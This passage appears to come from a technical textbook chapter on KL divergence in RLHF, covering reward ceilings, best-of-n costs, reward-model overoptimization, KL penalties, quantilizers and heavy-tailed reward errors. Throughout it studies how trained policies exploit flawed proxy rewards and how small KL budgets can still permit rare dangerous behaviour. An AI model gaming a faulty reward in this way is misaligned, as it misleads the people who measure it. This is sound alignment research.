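KL(policy || reference) = ln(1/p) + KL(policy || reference conditioned on success).

The last term is zero only if the policy is the reference model conditioned on success, the filtered model described earlier. This proves that, of all policies that always succeed, the filtered model diverges least from the reference model, by ln(1/p) nats. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the same proof. Sampling from the reference model until a response succeeds takes 1/p draws on average, so this minimum divergence is the natural logarithm of the expected number of draws.

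Among policies with a given success rate below 100%, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model keeps that model's relative odds among correct responses and among incorrect ones. To raise the success rate from 1% to 90%, it makes every correct response 90 times as likely and every incorrect one about a tenth as likely. Exponential tilting with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones produces this policy when β is about 0.15.

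Other policies with the same success rate can diverge much more from the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. In pretraining, they chose each label at random from the five correct ones. In one fine-tuning run, they labeled every even digit as 0. If the pretrained network had learned to give the five even labels equal probability, always answering 0 for even digits would raise the KL divergence ln 5, or 1.6 nats, above the minimum without making the classifier more accurate.

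### The ceiling on mean reward

Rewards are often scores on a scale, so a bound on events doesn't cover them fully. Suppose the reward for a prompt has a Gaussian distribution under the reference model, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then no policy within K nats of the reference can have a mean reward above

μ + σ√(2K).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

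E_policy[f] ≤ KL(policy || reference) + ln E_reference[exp(f)].

This is the earlier result that the penalized objective can't exceed β ln Z, written with β = 1 and f as the reward. Now set f = t × (reward − μ) for some positive number t. For a Gaussian reward, E_reference[exp(f)] is exp(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

gain in mean reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(2K)/2, so the bound is σ√(2K).

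Tilting reaches this ceiling exactly. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(reward/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. Shifting a Gaussian by a distance s produces a divergence of s²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a shift of σ√(2K). In Schulman's test case, for example, a shift of one standard deviation gave a divergence of 0.5 nats.

The gain grows with the square root of the budget. A budget of 0.5 nats can raise the mean reward by one standard deviation, but raising it by two takes 2 nats, three takes 4.5 and four takes 8. The relevant σ is the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt. Differences in reward between prompts don't count, because fine-tuning can't change which prompts the model receives.

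#### Rewards that are not Gaussian

The proof needs only that E_reference[exp(t × (reward − μ))] is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. A reward with this property is called sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed the ceiling for such rewards, which depends only on the reward's tails under the reference model. With somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound gains a term proportional to K. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that with very heavy tails a KL budget may not limit the reward at all.

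A reward's standard deviation can be too small to use as σ. In the medicine example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation under the reference model is 0.51. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy was 2.31 nats from the reference, so the ceiling on its gain would be 1.10, but its actual gain was 1.15. The ceiling fails because the best response is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of 1%, about ten times the total probability a Gaussian gives to values at least that far above the mean. For a reward with a fixed range, half the range is always a safe value of σ. Here that is 1, which raises the ceiling to 2.15.

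Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact formula for the optimal policy, which needs no assumption about tails:

gain in mean reward = β × [KL(policy\* || reference) + KL(reference || policy\*)].

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula follows from the tilting formula, in which the log-ratio of the two models is reward/β − ln Z. Averaging this log-ratio over each model's responses and subtracting one average from the other cancels ln Z. For a Gaussian reward, both divergences equal K and β is σ/√(2K), so their formula gives σ√(2K), the same as the square-root rule. They therefore go too far in saying that it disproves the rule. It does show that other reward distributions have other curves.

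A developer can estimate that curve before training by reweighting samples from the reference model for many values of β. Ziegler and colleagues used this reweighting for their sentiment task. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. Reweighting N samples never gives an estimated KL above ln N, so 10,000 samples can only cover budgets up to 9.2 nats.

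### What best-of-n sampling costs

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It changes no parameters, but its output follows a different distribution from the reference model's, so its KL divergence from the reference model is nonzero.

To calculate it, describe each response by its rank u, the fraction of the reference model's output that scores lower. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. A response of rank u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under the reference model, and its log-ratio is

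ln n + (n − 1) ln u.

The average of ln u over the selected responses is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

KL(best-of-n || reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is about ln n − 1 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000.

The table compares best-of-n with the ceiling when the reward is Gaussian. The gain is the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws, and the last column gives the KL at which tilting would achieve the same gain.

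| n | KL (nats) | Gain | Ceiling at this KL | Least KL for this gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 5.25 |

Best-of-n gets 91% to 94% of the possible gain in mean reward. It falls short because it also narrows the spread of rewards, which adds to the KL without raising the mean.

#### When the formula is only an upper bound

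Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound when the set of responses is finite. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returned the better output, its KL divergence from the model would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. Many papers have treated the formula as exact, which, according to Mroueh, it is when the reward varies continuously and each reward value belongs to a single response.

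The error is small when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ and no two responses have the same reward, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000, this bound is small only if δ is far below one in two million. Long responses often meet this condition, but short answers usually don't.

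With verifiable rewards, the formula overstates the divergence even for long responses, because all correct answers tie. If ties are settled at random, best-of-n keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect ones, so its divergence is exactly the binary divergence between the old and new success rates. For example, if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, best-of-n with n = 16 succeeds 81% of the time and has a divergence of 1.42 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. With n = 1,000, the divergence is 2.30 nats and the formula gives 5.91. So for a right-or-wrong reward, best-of-n reaches its success rate with the smallest possible divergence, but a plot based on the formula would make that divergence look larger than necessary.

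### A ceiling on change

Both inequalities limit what a policy can achieve with K nats of divergence, but a policy can move that far without achieving anything. Suppose a policy starts every response with a stock phrase that the reference model used 1% of the time. This requires at least 4.6 nats, the same minimum as raising a success rate from 1% to 100%, but it doesn't increase the reward if the reward ignores the phrase.

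Gao and colleagues make this point about policy changes unrelated to the reward. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Without a KL penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

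Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of their estimated optimum, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n was on or near the optimal curve at every KL. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even with the best run chosen from an extensive search over settings. The rewards came from learned models, so the curves show how efficiently each method raised its reward score but don't show whether people would prefer the results.

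Divergence beyond the minimum needed for an improvement may still contribute to it. The minimum-divergence policy makes correct responses more likely without otherwise changing the distribution, and a network may be unable to do that directly. It may have to learn to write longer solutions or check its work, which changes many tokens. If a policy's success rate goes from 50% to 90% with a divergence of 10 nats, the change in success rate accounts for only 0.37 of them, but some of the other 9.63 may come from changes that made the improvement possible.

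The inequalities are most useful for checking reported results. A policy whose average accuracy rises from 50% to 90% must have diverged from the reference model by at least 0.37 nats per response on those prompts. If the log shows 0.05, then probably the log reports a per-token average or covers different prompts, the accuracy test used different sampling settings, or the estimator is missing part of the divergence.

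## Divergence as a measure of optimization pressure

A training run can raise its reward score without improving the model. The score is usually a proxy reward, such as the output of a reward model, and strong optimization tends to find responses that the proxy overrates. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward, which represents what people want, falls. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They plotted both rewards against KL, and other researchers began to treat KL as a measure of optimization pressure, or how hard training has pushed a policy toward high proxy reward. For example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses KL as the "degree of optimization" for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

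KL divergence could show how close a run is to its peak performance or provide a common unit for comparing methods. It could also be a cause of overoptimization, in which case limiting it would fix the problem.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, they calculated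 the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero and wrote d for √KL. The gold reward then followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly it bends downward.

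These curves average over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 selected one about a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the usual one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of error, the gap between the gold score and what people want.

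### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold reward with respect to d is α − 2βd. It is zero at d = α/(2β), so the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), where the KL is α²/(4β²). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

The constants in this example are invented, but they match the experiment's findings that reinforcement learning gains less at low KL and reaches a higher peak.

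| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(1 − 0.2d) | d(0.5 − 0.15 ln d) |
| Gold reward at 4 nats | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 106 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 786 |

The best-of-n gain always disappears at 4 times the KL of the peak, and the reinforcement learning gain at e², or about 7.4 times. Both curves are fairly flat near the peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL still gives 91% of the maximum gain for best-of-n and 95% for reinforcement learning, while stopping at twice the peak's KL gives 83% and 92%. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore stop early.

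The location of the peak is much harder to predict for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β in the example were 10% lower, the best-of-n peak would move from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak would move from 106 to 223.

### A clock within one method

The best evidence that KL can measure how far optimization has gone comes from Gao and colleagues, who chose their best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the formula predicted the gold rewards well. They also checked how well their reinforcement learning formula extrapolates from low to high KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose that formula.

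The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for all sizes and only β needed to change, so a few proxies were enough to predict the peaks for other sizes. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters raised the initial gold reward and reduced the gain, but barely changed the KL at which gold reward peaked.

The reinforcement learning formula is a convenient fit with no known derivation. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't be right near the start of training. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

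*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on methods that have no separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the earlier result that β times the optimal policy's log-ratio equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on human comparisons by raising this quantity for the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

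"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports results for Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate stood in for the gold reward. As KL increased, the win rate usually rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best just a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in win rate.

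The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d = √KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning one. This suggests that win rates rise and then fall with √KL under many methods, and that the difference between the two formulas may not mean much outside the original experiment. The pattern also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues used an approximation of forward KL, so the direction of the divergence doesn't seem to affect whether it tracks optimization pressure.

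A KL limit that works for one model can be wrong for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models with a bonus for varied output instead of a penalty against the reference model. At similar KLs, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had overoptimized severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models had not collapsed. This conflicts with the earlier experiment, where the two policy sizes had almost identical peaks. The training methods differ, so both results can be right, but they give little reason to copy a KL limit from another run.

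Calibrating divergence as a measure of over-optimization also requires an estimate of the gold reward. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes how Anthropic researchers obtained one in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method needs no new labels, but it can't detect errors that both models share.

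KL seems to be a good measure of how far optimization has gone when the method, models and data stay the same and someone has measured the KL at which performance peaks. A KL of 10 nats by itself doesn't show how far optimization has gone.

### A poor unit for comparing methods

The same experiment gives strong evidence against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and more KL to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n always samples near the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, so changes accumulate.

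The same KL can mean very different progress toward overoptimization for different methods, so KL does not measure optimization pressure in a common unit. At 6.25 nats in the example above, best-of-n is at its peak, while reinforcement learning is at 6% of the KL at which it peaks. The true difference could be slightly larger, since Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula for best-of-n can overstate its KL.

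The reinforcement learning objective doesn't require this extra KL. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for KL-constrained reinforcement learning. A perfect optimizer would therefore use about as little KL as best-of-n. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in their objective discouraged wasted KL. That is probably only part of the explanation, because PPO fell far short of the optimum in the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

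Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour at a low KL, whereas changes unrelated to the reward, like the stock phrase in the previous section, raise KL without increasing the reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that proxy reward was a better common scale than KL divergence for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

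Proxy reward is also a flawed measure of how far optimization has progressed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) tested a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward near a threshold chosen to prevent overoptimization. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. A policy can evidently keep shifting among responses with equal proxy reward.

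Comparing methods at equal KL makes sense if the goal is to measure efficiency. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against KL for a new algorithm and PPO, and finds nearly the same curve for both. Both therefore get about the same reward-model score per nat, but testing whether they are equally close to overoptimizing would require a gold reward.

### The penalty and early stopping

If gold reward depends only on KL, a run that ends at 10 nats should have the same gold reward whether a penalty held it there or the developer stopped it. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that they all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which had the same effect as stopping early.

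"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalized objective favors this more efficient use of KL. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the paper's other experiments omit it. The paper notes that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

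At a given KL, the experiment's penalized policies had the same gold reward as the unpenalized ones but a higher proxy reward, so they were slightly more overoptimized as measured by the gap between the two rewards. This result doesn't support Lambert's claim that, although training may take longer to reach a given KL, a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at that KL.

Policies with equal gold rewards can still differ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a higher proxy reward at the same KL implies a different policy, which may generalize differently. It also notes that stopping at a chosen KL is an implicit form of KL regularization. The finding is therefore weak evidence that limiting KL is useless, and mainly shows that two ways of limiting it gave similar results.

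Later work suggests that the equivalence doesn't always hold. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. In theory, a weaker KL penalty should achieve the same result. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so the optimum after four rounds is the same as after one round with a quarter of the penalty.

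Resets reached a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty strength they tried. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate under the gold model rose from 62.2% with an ordinary penalty to 78.1% with resets, but for the larger of two Qwen models, resets made almost no difference. Their explanation is that long training between resets leads to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. Two runs with the same reward model and a similar KL can have quite different gold rewards.

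In a second experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on general instructions, stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, and had GPT-4.1 nano judge the results.

| Win rate | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Penalty on the gradient's size | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

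The KL penalty helped at every size here, though it should have added little if it were only a form of early stopping. The comparison isn't perfect, because the strength of each penalty was tuned and the stopping rule was based on win rate rather than KL. But the gains are large enough to suggest that a penalty can change which policy a run finds, as well as how far it goes.

### How much optimization the data can support

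The curves of gold reward against KL raise the practical question of how large a divergence budget a given amount of preference data justifies. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped beyond that point. They did not find a simple formula for the relationship.

Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Responses have independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a budget of K nats. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most

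σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the ceiling from the previous section, σ√(2K). The second comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about responses that weren't compared, so choosing one of them gives no expected gain. Even with perfect knowledge of the compared responses, the best choice is the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and the expected maximum of N draws is at most σ√(2 ln N).

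The developer can nearly reach this upper bound by picking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which reveals their full ranking. When the budget and the data are both large, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound, even if the comparisons are noisy.

The rule is to set K to about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. With p at 1%, K is about 5.7 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 8.0 for 300,000. Each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats, but the maximum gain grows only as √ln M.

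#### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them by best-of-n or exponential tilting. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimization, then fitted different functions of M to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation that each function explains, for four of their ten settings.

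| Proxy, labels and method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √ln M from ln M, because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole experiment, and in that range √ln M differs from a straight line in ln M by at most about 4% of the total rise. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies but showed no significant difference for the smallest one. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest one slightly better.

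The budget rule has less support than the growth formula. The fits concern the height of the peak, while the rule predicts the KL at which the peak occurs. The rule also depends on p, which nobody has measured for a real reward model. In the theory, p describes how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another, but a real reward model generalizes to responses that no comparison included. So the rule is useful for adjusting a known budget when there is more data, but much less useful for choosing the first budget. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies, so their results don't include the extra KL that reinforcement learning uses.

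### What makes the gold reward fall

The theory behind the budget rule doesn't predict a fall in gold reward. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the expected proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by the same amount. With this proxy, a larger budget may not help, but it can't lower the expected gold reward, so a decline must come from errors in the proxy.

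Random error in the proxy wouldn't make the gold reward fall either. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. Selecting for high proxy reward then selects equally for gold reward and for noise, so the gold reward keeps rising, at half the rate of the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of all the answers it was trained on.

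Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a minimal example with three possible responses, whose gold rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The preference data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Because human choices are noisy, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, a reward model fitted to convergence would score it infinitely higher than the first, and optimization would lead to a response with a gold reward of 0.

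With a finite error, the gold reward in the same case shows the familiar rise and fall. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and 3. The tilted policy then has the following gold reward:

| Penalty strength | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
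| 1/2 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 3.78 | 2.76 | 0.11 |

If the proxy had scored the third response correctly, the gold reward would have risen to 1 at a KL of 0.69 nats. Both cases use the same reference model and objective, so whether more optimization does harm depends only on the error in the reward.

Overoptimization without a reward model has a similar source. Rafailov and colleagues consider three responses and two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats these two responses equally. A policy that gives each of them half the time does this, but so does one that always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

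The most direct experimental evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They called a response unsupported if it contained any token that the model's predictions ruled out in that context. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses but on only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones, not much better than chance. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary training went on.

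They then penalized unsupported tokens instead of KL. The gold reward kept rising well past the KL at which it had started to fall for policies with a KL penalty. A large KL was therefore harmless as long as the policy stayed where the reward model had data. Both rewards came from models, and the result may be weaker with human judges, whose preferences vary more.

KL is best understood as a correlate of overoptimization. Developers usually train the reward model on responses from the reference model or a similar model, so a policy that moves away from the reference also tends to produce responses unlike the reward model's training data. How quickly this happens depends on the direction the policy moves. The same method with the same models tends to take a similar path each time, which would explain why KL is a good measure of how far optimization has progressed within one method but a poor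 one for comparing methods.

This also limits what a KL cap can do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a policy kept closer to the reference model still maximizes the same faulty reward within the smaller region. Improving the reward changes how much KL a policy can safely use. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of training a new reward model on fresh data partway through a run. They assume that α and β stay the same and that d adds up across stages, as it does for Schulman's normal distributions. Under these assumptions, dividing a run into k equal stages adds βd ln k to the final gold reward. In the earlier example, one new reward model halfway to d = 10.3 would raise the gold reward from 1.55 to 2.62 at the same total distance. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and the formula must fail for large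 k because it predicts unlimited gains.

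## Whether a small divergence guarantees safety

A KL cap can't correct a faulty reward, but it might still stop the policy from doing something dangerous in pursuit of that reward. The argument is that the reference model is safe and the policy stays close to it, so the policy is safe too. Cohen and colleagues summarize this as telling the agent, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do."

A language model gives almost every response some probability, so a "safe" reference model must mean one that rarely does anything dangerous. A fine-tuned model is usually called "close" to the reference if its KL divergence stays within a budget. Even if the reference is safe and the fine-tuned model is close to it, this makes the fine-tuned model safe only if a small KL divergence keeps rare events rare. Both premises are also doubtful in practice. The reference model only imitates the people its developers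 trust, and KL divergence compares word choices, which can have very different consequences.

### How common a rare event can become

The event inequality given earlier implies that a policy within 1 nat of the reference model can raise an event's probability from one in a million to about 9.5%. The policy does this by making every response in which the event happens 95,000 times as likely. Each of these responses has a log-ratio of 11.5 nats, but the other 90.5% of the policy's responses have a log-ratio of about −0.1, so the KL, which is the average over all of them, is only about 1 nat.

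A developer could instead cap the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities. If no response is more than e^K times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the same limit holds for any event. With K = 1, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model stays below three in a million under the policy.

| K (nats) | Highest probability under a KL cap | Highest probability under a ratio cap |
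|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The KL column shows the worst case, in which all of the policy's allowed divergence goes into making one dangerous event more likely. Training pushes the policy toward this case only if the reward favours the event. But developers most need the guarantee when the reward is faulty, and a faulty reward may well favour the event.

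The size of the harm matters as well as its frequency. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small KL can accompany an arbitrarily large change in the worst outcomes. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that one loss in a million exceeds 13.8. Adding 23.8 to two losses in every million raises that one-in-a-million threshold to at least 23.8, yet the KL between the new and old distributions is at most 0.00003 nats. Losses this rare may not matter to someone who uses a model once, but they should concern a developer whose model acts millions of times a day.

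These bounds apply only to the prompts used to measure the divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in how often a judge labels responses unsafe, but notes that the bound doesn't apply to plain chat, because training penalized KL in a different context. Large parameter changes can add little to the measured KL if they barely affect responses in the training context.

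### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent that caps the ratio by design. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, states that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution therefore has at most a 10-in-a-million chance under the first quantilizer and a 100-in-a-million chance under the second.

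The guarantee holds because every action in the top fraction q becomes exactly 1/q times as likely and every other action becomes impossible. The largest log-ratio and the KL are therefore both ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 for the top 1%. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar property. The formula for its density shows that no response becomes more than n times as likely. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats and can raise a one-in-a-million event to at most 16 in a million. Another policy with the same KL could give that event a probability of 17%. A developer can therefore learn much more about a policy's safety from the method that produced it than from its KL.

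Multiplying the base distribution's expected cost by 1/q gives a valid upper limit on the quantilizer's expected cost only if the cost is never negative. The forum post *when to use quantilization* describes this as the original setting for quantilizers, in which whatever the designer left out of the utility function can only make outcomes worse. If the designer also left out some benefits, those benefits could offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer might then select the harms without the benefits. The post's reason for trusting the base distribution is that people may forget to list a possible failure, but they probably won't forget one they often commit themselves.

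MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and perform poorly in repeated games. The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If each decision can multiply the probability of a disaster by 10, six decisions can multiply it by a million. A cap on the probability ratio is also hard to verify for a trained network, because the response with the largest ratio may never appear in a sample.

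### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. They ask whether a KL penalty ensures that a policy with a higher proxy reward also has a higher utility. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

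"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference model, then for any target mean reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy meets both. Such a policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and keeps the relative odds among responses on each side of the threshold. The rare responses above t add at least about c to the mean reward. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of 1/P(reward > t), where P is the probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

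Suppose, for example, that the reward under the reference model follows a Pareto distribution, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The mean reward is 2, and the mean of the rewards above t is 2t. Raising the probability of exceeding t to 5/t therefore adds about 10 to the overall mean.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference | Probability of exceeding it, policy | KL (nats) | Gain in mean reward |
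|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 2,500 | 10% | 0.46 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 1 in 250,000 | 1% | 0.068 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 25 million | 0.1% | 0.0091 | 10.0 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.01% | 0.0011 | 10.0 |

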